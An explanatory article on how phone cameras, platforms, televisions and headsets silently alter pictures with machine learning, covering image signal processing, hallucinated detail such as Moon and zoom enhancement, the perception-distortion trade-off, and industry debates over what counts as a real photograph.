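# Silent AI alteration of what cameras and displays show users

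## How cameras and screens produce the picture a user sees

During the total solar eclipse of 12 August 2026, some people who photographed the Sun with a Xiaomi 17 Ultra phone got pictures that showed the Moon's craters on the Sun. Digital Camera World's *I can’t stop laughing at these failed viral smartphone eclipse photos* (2026) traced the pictures to a "supermoon" mode that enhances photographs of the Moon, based on users' posts and one comparison of several phones. Creative Bloq (2026) reported that the mode came on automatically, and the mode's software apparently classified the Sun as the Moon because it appeared as a dark orange disc through a protective filter.

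This was a conspicuous case of silent alteration, which is a change that a system makes to a picture by default, without telling someone who relies on the picture in time for them to take account of it. Phones, video platforms, televisions and headsets now all change pictures in this way using machine learning, in which a program learns from examples instead of following rules that an engineer wrote. Most of the changes are small, and many improve the picture. There is also no untouched original that a person could look at for comparison, because a digital photograph only becomes a picture through processing.

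### From light to a saved file

The processing happens in the image signal processor (ISP), the hardware and software that turn the sensor's readings into a finished picture. Phones depend on it heavily to make up for their small sensors and apertures, according to *Mobile Computational Photography*, a survey by Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues (2021) from Google and York University in Toronto. A phone's sensor measures roughly 5 by 4 millimetres, against 36 by 24 in many single-lens reflex cameras, and its aperture lets in about a hundredth of the light. The phone also has about a hundred times the computing power of those cameras.

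The sensor is a grid of detectors that measure only brightness. A mosaic of red, green and blue filters covers them, so each detector records one colour. The ISP first cleans up these readings. It subtracts the small value the sensor records even in complete darkness, replaces the readings of dead detectors with values estimated from their neighbours, and brightens the corners, where the lens delivers less light. The manufacturer maps the dead detectors and dark corners at the factory.

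Next the ISP fills in colour, a step called demosaicing. A pixel behind a red filter has no green or blue reading, so the ISP estimates both from the pixels around it, giving more weight to similar neighbours to keep edges sharp. Two of the three colour values at every pixel are therefore estimates, and Delbracio and colleagues joke in a footnote that a naive consumer may be shocked to hear that "2/3 of their image is made up". The estimates are good because each is based on measurements of the same scene taken a pixel or two away.

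Noise is random variation in brightness. Some of it is unavoidable because light arrives in discrete particles. To reduce noise, the image signal processor (ISP) usually replaces the value of pixel $i$ with a weighted average, $\sum_j w_{ij} y_j$, where $y_j$ is the noisy value of pixel $j$ and the weight $w_{ij}$ is larger when the two pixels, or the small patches around them, look more alike. Stronger averaging removes more noise, but if it is too strong it also removes skin texture and grass.

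A phone can also reduce noise by combining several frames. While the camera app is open, the phone keeps recording frames into a loop of memory, so some of the frames used in a photograph were captured before the user pressed the shutter. The ISP picks one frame close to that moment as its base, aligns the others to it and merges them, producing a photograph that covers a short stretch of time. It merges the raw readings, before filling in colour. If nothing moved, averaging $N$ frames would divide the noise by $\sqrt{N}$, so nine frames would leave a third of it. To handle movement, HDR+, a Google method that was among the first of its kind to reach a mass market, compares the frames tile by tile. It blends in tiles that differ from the base by less than noise would explain, and keeps the base where the difference is much larger.

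The ISP then corrects the white balance. It estimates the colour of the light in the scene and divides each colour channel by that estimate, so that white paper looks white under a yellow lamp. Next, it looks up each colour in a table and replaces it with one the manufacturer prefers, sometimes with separate adjustments for skin. Specialists called "golden eye" experts tune these tables by hand. Delbracio and colleagues report that makers may tune the same camera differently by region, with a more vivid look in Asia and South America than in Europe and North America. This step is a matter of taste and does not correct any lens or sensor error, and it predates the use of neural networks in phones.

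Tone adjustment reduces the sensor's 1,024 to 16,384 brightness levels to the 256 or 1,024 of an ordinary finished image. Sharpening raises the contrast along edges. If the user has zoomed in further than the lens can, the ISP crops the picture and enlarges the rest by calculating new pixels between the existing ones. Finally, the ISP compresses the result, usually as a JPEG, and saves it with the time, place and exposure settings. Makers vary the order of these steps, but the steps themselves have been stable. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) describes the conventional pipeline as having much the same core steps.

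### Where trained networks have come in

All of these steps can run as subtractions, divisions, weighted averages and table look-ups, which an engineer can write down and inspect. A neural network holds thousands or millions of numbers set by training on examples, and nobody can tell from reading them what it will do to a given picture. *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (Masud, Punnappurath and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Samsung and the University of Toronto, describes the use of neural networks in the ISP, especially for long zoom and dark scenes, where conventional methods struggle.

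Some of these networks already run on consumer phones. Google's *How we made Pixel’s Night Sight even faster* describes one that removes noise from night photographs on the Pixel 7, which previously required more frames or longer exposures. Samsung combines more than ten frames of the Moon and then applies a learned "detail enhancement engine". At long zoom, the Pixel 10 Pro uses a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, to fill in details that the sensor could not capture, according to Google's *See Pixel 10 Pro's new zoom tech in action*. *The Pixel 11 series* (Boone and Rathi, 2026) announced an increase in that zoom from 100 to 120 times. As recently as 2021, Delbracio and colleagues judged the best networks for aligning frames, a much simpler task, too demanding for many smartphones.

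"The camera uses AI" can describe two quite different arrangements, and a research design from Samsung contains both. Afifi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Neural Image Signal Processing*, adjust the overall tone of a picture with a formula,

$$f(x) = \frac{x^{a}}{x^{a} + \left(c\,(1-x)\right)^{b}},$$

where $x$ is the brightness of a pixel in one colour channel, from 0 to 1. A small network examines the picture and chooses $a$, $b$ and $c$, which govern the contrast of the midtones, the depth of the shadows and the treatment of the highlights. With all three at 1, the formula leaves the picture as it was. An engineer can read the three numbers and know what happened. And because equal brightness going in always gives equal brightness coming out, this step can lift a face out of shadow but has no means of drawing a crater on an evenly lit disc.

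The noise-removal network in the same design works without that restraint and outputs the pixels themselves. It was trained on pairs of noisy and clean pictures. The clean ones came from Adobe's own AI noise remover, because photographing truly clean ones takes a long time and yields little variety. Although its designers call the pipeline neural, white balance and colour conversion are still plain multiplication, and a conventional algorithm from 2007 can fill in the colours.

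A neural network that outputs pixels can add things that were never in front of the lens. Masud and colleagues place most of this risk at the end of the processing chain, in zoom and low-light enhancement, because the earlier steps generally aim to recover the signal accurately. Their reasoning is sound, but they tested public research models, since outsiders can hardly obtain the intermediate images inside a commercial image signal processor. Buyers can't easily see what happens inside one either. According to Engadget's *Apple's iPhone 18 Pro camera innovations went well beyond megapixels and AI*, when Apple introduced the phone, it credited sharper shots to a "new computational imaging pipeline" and barely mentioned AI. That description doesn't specify which steps a network performs.

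### Why the preview and the saved photo can differ

A phone's viewfinder refreshes about 30 times a second, which leaves about 33 milliseconds for each image, too little time to merge a burst of frames. Chen and Hasinoff (2020) explain in *Live HDR+ and Dual Exposure Controls on Pixel 4 and 4a* that, as a result, a sky could look white in the viewfinder of older Pixel phones but blue in the photograph. By 2020, HDR+, the software that produced the photograph, was merging between 3 and 15 frames and adjusting brightness separately in each region of the picture. To make the viewfinder match more closely, Google used a neural network that takes a low-resolution version of the scene and predicts a brightness curve for each small tile. The phone then blends the curves of the four nearest tiles at every pixel. The new viewfinder came much closer to the final photograph, though it was still an approximation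 produced with less computation.

A photo in the user's library can also change after the user has looked at it. Apple lets a camera app store a lightly processed "proxy" photo there as a placeholder, so that the user can take the next picture at once. The system produces the final version after the user has left the camera. In the talk *Implement high resolution photo capture*, Apple camera engineer Setia recommends this feature for keeping an app responsive.

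Some owners notice that the saved photo differs from the preview. Android Authority relayed complaints about the Pixel 9, including one from a user whose orange Shelby had the right colour in the viewfinder but the wrong one in the saved file. Another user described opening the gallery and seeing the good version for a split second before the processing was applied. These anecdotes do not identify the step responsible, but they do show a practical problem with the preview. The photographer is often the only person who can compare a picture with the scene, and tends to do so while shooting, using an image that the phone then replaces.

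### After the camera

Viewers seldom see the saved file itself. A platform that receives a photo or video usually decodes it and writes several new copies, at different sizes and with stronger compression, so that it loads on slow connections. While making these copies, the platform can also process the picture in other ways, such as removing noise or sharpening it.

A television then fits the picture to its screen. A 4K panel has about 8.3 million pixels and a high-definition frame about 2.1 million, so the television must calculate three of every four pixels it shows. It can average neighbouring pixels, as a camera does when it fills in colour, or run a network that has learned from pairs of coarse and sharp images what fine detail tends to look like. A computer's graphics chip can do the same for games and web video. Many displays also cannot show the full brightness range of a high-dynamic-range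 photo, which holds both deep shadows and very bright lights. *HDR photo editing with machine learning* (LeGendre and Bleibel, 2024) notes that software often downgrades such photos to suit the screen. The paper's own model does the reverse, extending the range of standard photos for editing in Google Photos. Because screens differ in how they fit detail and brightness, the same file can look noticeably different on two of them.

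Headsets that cover the eyes alter the view most, because the wearer sees the room only through outward-facing cameras. Since those cameras are not where the eyes are, the software has to estimate how far away each surface is, redraw the scene from each eye's position, and fill in areas that no camera could see. It does this many times a second and normally saves no file that anyone could examine afterwards.

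Each stage processes the output of the previous one. A television has no access to a phone's sensor readings, so if the phone adds craters to a photo of the moon, the television sharpens them exactly as it would real ones.

### What counts as silent alteration

Silent alteration, as defined at the start, is not necessarily bad. *What constitutes a Deep Fake?* (Meding and Sorge, 2024) lists steps that cameras often perform automatically without the user necessarily being aware of them, including filling in colour, repairing faulty pixels, removing noise and straightening lens distortion. All of these can count as silent alteration, and hardly anyone would want a notice about each. How much an alteration matters depends largely on whether a different scene would have produced a different picture. The eclipse photos failed this test because the craters in them did not come from the Sun's appearance.

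The words "by default" exclude edits that a user asks for. Meding and Sorge mention the photo editor Luminar Neo, which has a slider that slims a person's torso. Whoever moves the slider knows about the change. If they post the picture without disclosing the edit, viewers may well feel deceived, but the user chose to conceal it.

Someone who makes a deepfake sets out to falsify a particular picture, often of a particular victim, whereas in silent alteration a company decides once how a device or service will process every picture, usually without meaning to deceive anyone. The EU's AI Act, however, does not mention intent in its definition of a deep fake, which covers manipulated content that "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". Meding and Sorge argue that this wording leaves too much open, and they cite Samsung's processing of Moon photos as one of the features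 that make it hard to say what counts as a deep fake.

A change that the maker mentions only deep in a settings menu is a borderline case of silent alteration. Samsung's support page explains how its phones enhance the Moon and how to turn this off under "Scene Optimiser" in the camera settings. Xiaomi's users can also turn off the supermoon mode. The alteration is no longer silent for an owner who has read the explanation. But at least some of the eclipse photographers seem to have discovered the mode from its results, and totality lasts only minutes, so this kind of notice tends not to reach users in time. It also doesn't reach people who are sent the picture, because they never see the menu.

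### Who knows what

The photographer, the person depicted, the uploader and the viewer may each have a stake in the same picture. These roles are sometimes filled by one person and sometimes by four strangers.

The photographer has the best chance of catching a change, having been at the scene and controlled the camera's settings. Some phones improve that chance. Android Authority reports that the Pixel 10 Pro keeps the unprocessed photo beside the AI-enhanced one. The person depicted is the best judge of their own face but has no say over the settings and may never see the result. An uploader may have received the file from somebody else and have no memory of the scene to check it against. They also may not notice that the copy the platform serves to others differs from the one they sent. The viewer generally has the least to go on. If the Pixel's owner forwards only the enhanced photo,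 later recipients cannot compare it with the original, so an alteration the owner could see is silent for them.

When a screen alters a picture, the viewer can be better placed to find out than the person who took it. A television's owner can find its picture settings, but the photographer and the uploader cannot learn what that television does to their work. A headset wearer is both photographer and viewer, and the person depicted may be standing a metre away, unable to see what the device is showing.

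## Correction, reconstruction and invention

Brightening the dark corners of a photograph, merging nine noisy frames into one and drawing craters on the Sun all produce pixel values that no detector recorded, but those values come from different sources.

Correction removes a known error of the lens or sensor and adds no new content. Brightening the corners of a picture is correction because the image signal processor applies the same factors every time, whatever the scene. Reconstruction estimates detail from weak or partial measurements of the actual scene, such as several blurred frames. Invention, which engineers call hallucination, adds detail based on what a model learned elsewhere, not on the scene.

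An invented detail can be accurate. A network trained on thousands of brick walls may add bricks to a blurry image of a wall and get them roughly right. The bricks are still invented, because the network would have added much the same ones to a wall with an unusual pattern.

Two edits that Meding and Sorge describe help distinguish these terms. Software can now find and remove both dust spots and power lines with little or no human help. Dust sits on the sensor, so removing its spot corrects a camera error, although the software still has to estimate the small patch that the dust covered. A power line is part of the scene, and removing it replaces that part with invented sky.

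The colour tables that makers tune to taste don't count as correction, reconstruction or invention, since they change colours without adding detail. They can't add a letter to a car's number plate, but they can still mislead someone about the car's colour.

### Why many scenes fit one measurement

Engineers describe what a camera does to a scene with a short equation:

$$y = Ax + n$$

Here $x$ is the scene, written as a list of brightness values at the finest level of detail anyone wants. The matrix $A$ represents the measurement, including lens blur and sampling by a limited number of detectors. The noise is $n$, and $y$ is what the sensor records. Recovering $x$ from $y$ is an inverse problem, which is hard because $A$ usually discards information.

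Take four narrow stripes, each white (1) or black (0), and two detectors that each cover two stripes and record the average. Then

$$A = \tfrac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The pattern white, black, white, black gives readings of 0.5 and 0.5. So do the reverse pattern and an even grey. In general, for any pattern $z$ with $Az = 0$, the scenes $x$ and $x + z$ produce the same reading apart from noise, and no computation on that reading can tell them apart.

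A second frame can show which stripes are black and which are white. Suppose the next detector along in the first frame read 1, so stripes 5 and 6 are both white. The photographer's hand then shifts the camera by one stripe, so that one detector averages stripes 2 and 3 and the other averages stripes 4 and 5. If both detectors again read 0.5, stripe 4 must be black, because its neighbour, stripe 5, is white. Then stripe 3 must be white, stripe 2 black and stripe 1 white. This is reconstruction, because every stripe follows from measurements and nothing came from other pictures. Google's *How Pixel’s AI Zoom Delivers Clear Photos From Far Away* describes how a phone does this by taking a burst of photos and using the natural movement of the hand to gather more detail than one shot could, which gives clear results up to 30 times zoom.

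Noise limits how much can be recovered, because each step in the chain doubles a reading and subtracts the previous answer, so errors accumulate. A typical error of 0.05 in each reading becomes 0.1 in stripe 4 and 0.2 in stripe 1, which still leaves black distinguishable from white. With an error of 0.25 in each reading, the error in stripe 1 is as large as the difference between black and white. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026) cites work by Bhadra and colleagues on the same two problems, in which false structure can arise in parts of an object that did not contribute to the measurement or that no method can restore stably.

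Where the measurement runs out, something else has to choose among the scenes that fit. Bayes' rule shows how the two influences combine:

$$p(x \mid y) \propto p(y \mid x)\, p(x)$$

The term $p(y \mid x)$ is how likely the reading would be if the scene were $x$. The term $p(x)$ is how common such scenes are, which a network learns from its training pictures. If an 8 on a number plate is a hundred times more likely than a B to produce a particular smudge, $p(x)$ hardly affects the result. If both are equally likely to produce it, the result depends only on $p(x)$, and the camera draws whichever character was more common in training.

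Most detail falls between these extremes, so there is no sharp boundary between reconstruction and invention, and one picture can contain both. Past 30 times zoom, the Pixel still captures several frames, but then uses generative AI to rebuild the image with what Google calls "new, detail-rich pixels". Older methods also rely on expectations; filling in colour, for example, works because neighbouring pixels tend to look alike. That expectation can smear an edge, but it is too general to produce a legible letter, whereas a network trained on text can produce one.

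### How researchers define hallucination

Researchers agree more on the equation than on what counts as hallucination. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) sets three conditions for hallucination: the procedure introduces or greatly amplifies the content, the content looks meaningful rather than like random noise, and it is not faithful to the scene in a way that the measurement justifies. Under this definition, blur and missing texture are errors but not hallucinations. Read strictly, the definition also covers lucky guesses, which match the scene without justification from the measurement, so it is the closest technical counterpart to invention.

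*HalluGen* (2025) divides hallucinations by whether they contradict the measurement. Software can check this by applying $A$ to the finished picture and comparing the result with $y$. A picture of four white stripes fails the check because it would have produced readings of 1. A picture of black, white, black, white passes, even if the real stripes were in the opposite order. Detecting that kind of error requires the true scene or outside knowledge, and the person looking at a finished photo usually has neither.

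*Hallucination Score* (2025) uses a narrower definition. It always counts content that could not plausibly have been in the low-resolution input, but it counts content that merely differs from the true scene only to the extent that it looks anomalous. A well-formed B in place of an 8 on a license plate would therefore seem to score low. This definition suits a company that wants to avoid pictures with distorted faces, but not someone who wants to read the plate.

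### Training for accuracy gives blur

A network learns by adjusting its numbers to reduce a penalty, and the choice of penalty largely determines whether it blurs or invents. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, explain why. The usual penalty is squared error, the average squared difference between each output pixel and the true one. The output that minimises it is the average of all the scenes that could have produced the reading, weighted by their probability:

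$$\hat{x}(y) = \mathbb{E}[X \mid Y = y]$$

If the two opposite stripe patterns are equally likely, the best output under this penalty is an even grey, which is never very wrong but looks like neither pattern.

Blau and Michaeli demonstrated the effect with a picture made of 100 small images, mostly handwritten digits with some blank squares. They added noise and calculated the output with the least squared error. The digits came out blurry, although every digit in the collection had crisp strokes. They also picked the single most probable image for each square. This avoided the blur, but the method returned more blanks as the noise grew. Blank squares are all identical while every handwritten digit is slightly different, so a blank was often the most probable image.

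To get sharp results, engineers add a penalty for looking unrealistic. In a generative adversarial network, a second network learns to distinguish the first one's output from real pictures, and the first one learns to produce output that the second can't distinguish. The total penalty is

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{distortion}} + \lambda\,\ell_{\text{adv}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much realism counts. An even grey now costs a lot, because real stripes never look like that. A sharp pattern that happens to be the wrong way round incurs no realism penalty at all. When Blau and Michaeli trained versions of a noise remover with $\lambda$ between 0 and 0.3, the results went from "blurry and accurate to sharp and inaccurate".

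Masud and colleagues used this difference to make test material. Real-ESRGAN, a public upscaling network, was released in two versions, one trained with a reconstruction penalty alone and the other trained further with an adversarial penalty. Masud and colleagues treated the first version's output as authentic and the second's as hallucinated. The first output is not strictly authentic, because a learned network has enlarged it fourfold, but comparing the two isolates what the extra training for realism adds.

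### The perception-distortion trade-off

Blau and Michaeli proved that there is a limit on how accurate and how realistic any algorithm can be at once, so a better network can't entirely remove the need to choose between the two.

They define distortion as the average difference between the output and the true picture, by any measure of difference. They define perceptual quality without reference to the true picture. It is the distance $d(p_X, p_{\hat{X}})$ between the statistical distribution of real pictures and the distribution of the algorithm's outputs, so a smaller distance is better. With one common choice of distance, called total variation, it has a direct meaning. The best possible observer, shown one picture that is equally likely to be real or processed, identifies which it is with probability

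$$p_{\text{success}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\text{TV}}(p_X, p_{\hat{X}}).$$

At a distance of zero the observer can do no better than toss a coin.

The trade-off is then a function. For each allowed level of distortion $D$, it gives the smallest distance from realism that any algorithm can reach:

$$P(D) = \min_{p_{\hat{X}\mid Y}} d(p_X, p_{\hat{X}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\Delta(X, \hat{X})] \le D$$

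Here $\Delta$ is the chosen measure of difference. Blau and Michaeli prove that $P(D)$ never rises as $D$ rises. They also prove that for most common choices of $d$ the curve is convex, so it is steepest where accuracy is highest. An algorithm close to the greatest possible accuracy can therefore gain a little more only by giving up a lot of realism. An algorithm far from this limit can improve in both accuracy and realism. They compared 16 upscaling methods at fourfold enlargement, and none was both very accurate and very realistic on any of the six distortion measures they used.

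For squared error they also give a bound on the price of perfect realism. If $D_{\min}$ is the lowest distortion that any method can reach, and $D_{\max}$ is the lowest that a perfectly realistic method can reach, then

$$D_{\max} \le 2 D_{\min}.$$

A simple method proves the bound. It picks one of the scenes that fit the reading at random, with each scene's chance equal to its probability, instead of averaging them all. The true scene and the output are then independent draws from the same distribution, so their expected squared difference is twice the variance. Since the variance is $D_{\min}$, the error is $2D_{\min}$. For example, if a single pixel is ink (1) with probability 0.8 and paper (0) otherwise, outputting the average, 0.8, gives an expected squared error of 0.16. Drawing ink 80% of the time and paper 20% gives 0.32. In some settings, a realistic method can have a lower error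 than the bound.

A factor of two in squared error probably matters little for a holiday photograph. But squared error doesn't reflect what the pixels mean. The strokes that separate an 8 from a B occupy few pixels, so a network can keep its average error low and still get the character wrong. Blau and Michaeli also give the extreme case of a program that ignores its input and returns randomly chosen real photographs. Its perceptual quality would be perfect, so a realistic look is no evidence that a picture is accurate.

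The same conflict affects image and video compression, where bits are scarce rather than light. Claude Shannon's classical theory describes how accurately a decoder can restore a signal from a given number of bits. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) describes how Blau and Michaeli added a realism constraint to that theory.

### Six characters on a number plate

Masud and colleagues illustrate the risk with a number plate too distant for the lens to resolve. AI zoom turns the R into an A and the M into an N, and makes the 8 look like a B. They consider most invented content in today's cameras harmless, such as crisper edges and texture, but even small errors matter in text.

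Suppose a plate has six unreadable characters, and a network draws each one correctly with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The chance that the whole plate is right is

$$0.8^6 \approx 0.26.$$

About three plates in four contain at least one wrong character. The most common result, at 39%, is exactly one error. To get the whole plate right 95% of the time, the network would have to get each character right about 99.1% of the time. Every version looks equally sharp, because training for realism has removed the blur that viewers would have taken as a warning.

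The figure of 0.8 assumes that the network always draws the most probable character. If it instead picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, as in the proof of the bound, then with two candidates at 0.8 and 0.2 for each position, it matches the truth with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$, and the whole plate is right only about 10% of the time. The 26% figure also assumes that errors in different characters are independent. If the network tends to get all the characters right or all of them wrong, depending on how badly a plate is blurred, more than 26% of plates are correct, up to 80% in the extreme case, but the wrong plates contain more errors.

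A blurry image of a number plate can be more useful than the sharpened version. If a viewer can narrow each of six characters to two possibilities, they have 64 possible plates, which they could compare with a register or the make of the car. The sharpened version shows one of the 64 and gives no sign of the others.

Errors are easier to detect in some subjects than in others. In another example from Masud and colleagues, low-light enhancement made a QR code look better but left it unreadable, so anyone who tried to scan it would notice. In a third, AI zoom changed the direction of a person's gaze and the shape of their mouth and teeth, and no similar check would reveal those errors.

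### Scene dependence

A practical way to tell reconstruction from invention is to ask whether the picture would have been different if the scene had been. A picture has scene dependence in some respect if it would have differed in that respect had the scene done so. The answer can differ from one feature to another. The photograph of the distant car may depend on the scene for the car's colour and position but hardly at all for the third character of its plate.

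The idea comes from the philosopher Kendall Walton's essay "Transparent Pictures" (1984). Walton argued that photographs are transparent, meaning that someone looking at a photograph of a dead relative literally sees the relative, though indirectly, as one does through a mirror or telescope. Paintings don't allow this. A different scene would usually have produced a different picture in either case, but a painting depends on the scene through the painter's beliefs. An explorer who hallucinates a dinosaur in an empty jungle clearing will sketch the dinosaur, but it won't appear in the explorer's photograph.

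A trained network in the camera weakens this contrast. The network has no beliefs in the ordinary sense, but its learned expectation shapes the picture as the painter's belief did in Walton's example. When that expectation determines a detail, the detail appears in the picture whether or not it was in the scene.

Walton also considered a machine that responds to light automatically but prints a written description of the scene instead of a picture. Its output depends on the scene without passing through anyone's beliefs, yet reading it is not seeing. One reason is that people looking at a photograph confuse things that look alike, such as a house and a barn, while people reading a description are more likely to confuse similar words, such as "house" and "hearse". Generative zoom is hard to classify because it produces a picture, but its mistakes can follow the categories in its training data,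 turning an unusual character into a common one.

Later philosophers have kept the dependence but dropped the claim about literal seeing. Jonathan Cohen and Aaron Meskin argued in "On the Epistemic Value of Photographs" (2004) that seeing an object also carries information about where it is relative to one's own body, which a photograph does not give. In "Photographs as Evidence" (2008), they further developed their alternative, that a photograph is valuable because it carries information about how things looked and because viewers believe that photographs as a kind do so. If silent alteration leaves viewers unable to tell which photographs contain invented detail, they have a reason to doubt that belief and to trust all photographs less, including those without any invented detail.

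Anyone who controls the scene can run the test, for example by photographing a card of random letters from too far away for the camera to resolve them, changing some letters, photographing it again and comparing the pictures with the cards. In 2023 a Reddit user ran a similar test on a Samsung phone, using a deliberately blurred image of the Moon. The changes in the picture have to match the changes in the scene over many trials, because a network can produce the right letters by luck and noise alone can make two pictures differ. Passing shows that the picture depends on the scene, which is only part of accuracy. A camera that swapped red and blue would pass and still mislead anyone who didn't know about the swap.

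Laboratories want similar assurance for scans where they can't alter the subject. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) proposes algorithms for assessing whether a method's reconstructions can be trusted, and tests them on accelerated MRI and enlarged satellite images.

### "There is no such thing as a real picture"

Some people in the industry doubt that any of these distinctions is meaningful. The best-known statement of this view came in early 2024 from Patrick Chomet, then Samsung's head of customer experience, in TechRadar's *‘There is no such thing as a real picture’*. Recalling the dispute over Samsung's Moon photographs, Chomet said, "There is no real picture, full stop." Chomet argued that any sensor only reproduces what it captures, and that once AI has optimised the zoom, the focus and the scene, nobody can say whether the result is real or "all filters".

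As an argument against disclosure, it has four steps:

1. All photographs are processed.
2. So no unprocessed picture exists to serve as a standard.
3. So there is no principled line between processing and fabrication.
4. So a camera that adds detail has nothing special to disclose.

Step 1 was already true before computers. Meding and Sorge point out that, even on film, the photographer's position, focal length, depth of field and lighting can give completely different impressions of the same object.

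Step 2 is true only of finished pictures. The sensor's readings exist before most of the processing, and a camera can keep them. In September 2026, Apple (2026) announced Reference Image, an iPhone 18 Pro mode that captures digitally signed sensor data so that users can prove a photo's authenticity. Apple promises that this will make it easy to verify "exactly what the camera sensor saw". Gregory (2026) quotes that line in a broadly welcoming analysis, *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* Masud and colleagues at Samsung also rely on a standard. They treat the image just before the AI enhancement as authentic, and their method for recovering it assumes that such an image exists. In any case, assessing scene dependence means comparing the finished picture with the scene, which doesn't require an unprocessed picture.

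The argument fails at step 3, because two things can differ without a sharp boundary between them. Reconstruction does shade into invention, and nobody can name the exact likelihood at which one becomes the other. But day and night differ even though dusk has no sharp edges, and traffic laws still set a time for switching on headlights. Likewise, stripes determined by several frames differ from letters that a network adds because they are common, even though many pictures lie in between.

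The serious difficulty is deciding in practice which alterations to disclose. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* reports that Bhadra and colleagues' maps of possible hallucinations need a threshold, that no universal rule exists for choosing one, and that a threshold that works for one task may fail in another. A disclosure rule would also have to set its threshold for a particular purpose, because one that suits a photo of a sunset is unlikely to suit a photo of a number plate.

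Isaac Reynolds, who leads Google's Pixel camera team, makes a more careful version of the point in *The newest Pixels put generative AI right inside the camera*. He treats the diffusion model behind the phone's long zoom as a variation on what phone cameras have done for years. Earlier algorithms also tried to improve detail and produced artefacts, which engineers removed in updates. This is a persuasive history of the engineering, but it doesn't show that the results are alike. An artefact of heavy sharpening, such as a pale halo along a roof, usually looks like a fault, whereas a diffusion model can produce a wrong letter that looks like a real one.

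Step 4 would not follow even if step 3 were true. If invention were only a matter of degree, a camera could still tell users when the degree was high. The argument does show that a notice about all processing would be useless, since it would appear on every photograph. Chomet did not take step 4. In the same TechRadar interview, Chomet called questions of authenticity "very important", spoke of a "big customer need to distinguish between the real and the new", and said that Samsung's Generative Edit tool therefore adds a watermark and changes the metadata.

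Chomet drew the line according to whether the user wants to capture a moment as accurately and completely as possible or make something new. On this view, heavy AI processing stays on the "real" side as long as it serves the wish to capture the moment. Chomet's examples were erasing shadows and reflections, but those were in the scene, and wanting an accurate picture doesn't imply wanting them removed. Intention distinguishes deliberate edits from ordinary photographs well enough, but it can't distinguish reconstruction from invention inside the camera, because the photographer's intention is the same in both cases.

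The remark annoyed people who care about photography, and PetaPixel's *Yes, Mr. Samsung Exec, There is Such a Thing* (2024) contradicted it in its headline. Pixel Envy's *Moon Zoom Questions*, which criticized the Moon pictures, called the choice between "enhanced" and "generated" increasingly "a distinction without a difference", given how much popular cameras already rely on computation. Yet the same post expresses concern about cameras treating more subjects this way, which makes sense only if it matters whether details come from the subject itself. It cites Xerox copiers whose compression software subtly changed numbers in documents.

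### Memory, or something that happened

Google and Apple have each offered a standard, and Google's is memory. PetaPixel's *If You Care About Photography, Apple’s Approach Should Have You Cheering* (2024) quotes Reynolds telling Wired that some edits help people create a moment that is "authentic to your memory and to the greater context" but perhaps not "to a particular millisecond". Inverse similarly described the Pixel camera's aim as letting people capture their memories as they want to remember them.

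This is a reasonable position for the edits Reynolds was discussing, which users ask for. Add Me, a Pixel feature, combines two photographs so that the person holding the phone can appear in the group. In Domus' *What is a photograph in the age of AI, according to Google* (2024), Google's Michael Specht describes using it on a glacier in Iceland, where there was nobody else to photograph the whole family. Everyone in the combined picture was there, and everyone involved knows how it was made.

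Memory works less well as a standard for changes a camera makes unasked. A photographer who never read a distant number plate has no memory of it for the picture to match. People also look at photographs to find out what they missed or to correct what they misremember, and a picture made to match their memory can't correct it. Viewers who weren't there have no memory of the scene.

Reynolds's latest statement puts more emphasis on choice. Gruber (2026), quoting an August 2026 Verge article by David Imel, reports Reynolds as saying that the gap between what two people want from a camera "is growing dramatically". Some want a perfectly optimised photo, while a growing number want one that feels "more authentic or traditional, by their definition". Google's response is Camera Looks, a set of styles on the Pixel 11 series that changes how the phone captures and renders a picture. Reynolds's definition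 makes authenticity a matter of each customer's taste, and a photograph can look traditional and still contain invented detail.

Jon McCormack, then Apple's vice president of camera software engineering, set out the company's standard in 2024 when he called a photograph "a personal celebration of something that really, actually happened". His examples ranged from a fancy cup of coffee to a parent's last breath. MacStories' *Apple's Definition of a "Photo"* praised this standard as a baseline and called Samsung's position nihilistic.

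McCormack repeated the idea in June 2026, in *Apple’s Camera Chief Thinks AI Can Give You Superpowers*: "A photograph is of something that actually happened." Apple was announcing two editing tools that generate new pixels: Extend, which adds space around a picture, and Spatial Reframe, which changes its perspective. Apple limits Extend to one use per picture and a 25% enlargement, and neither tool changes the main subject's face. The Verge's *Apple is embracing the fantasy of AI photo editing* concluded that Apple no longer seems to believe that photos should accurately capture reality. Users choose these edits, but the tools show how much invented background Apple now accepts in what it calls a photo.

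McCormack has since retired. Olma (2026), in *Apple’s iPhone Camera and Photos Software Chief Jon McCormack Leaves Company*, quotes a November 2026 Bloomberg report that his departure did not result from a disagreement over Apple's AI strategy.

Apple's standard is stricter than Google's because it refers to what happened rather than to what someone remembers. But a photograph of a passing car with three wrong characters on its plate still shows something that actually happened, because the car did pass. To rule out the wrong characters, the standard would have to apply to each detail that someone might rely on, and McCormack's published statements don't go that far.

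## Moon pictures, zoom and other detail supplied by the camera

A camera that adds detail to a particular kind of subject generally uses two networks, a recogniser and an enhancer. The recogniser classifies what is in the frame. If it finds a subject on its list, the image signal processor runs the enhancer, which was trained on many pictures of that subject to reproduce its fine detail. The recogniser can misidentify the subject, and the enhancer can add inaccurate detail.

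### Why phones started with the Moon

The Moon is only about half a degree wide. The longest lens on Samsung's Galaxy S23 Ultra, equivalent to 230 millimetres on a full-frame camera, captures it about 230 pixels wide in a 12-megapixel picture. At 100 times zoom the Moon is about 2,300 pixels wide, so the phone has to produce roughly a hundred pixels for every one it measured. Merging frames recovers only some of the missing detail, because the small lens blurs the finest detail before it reaches the sensor.

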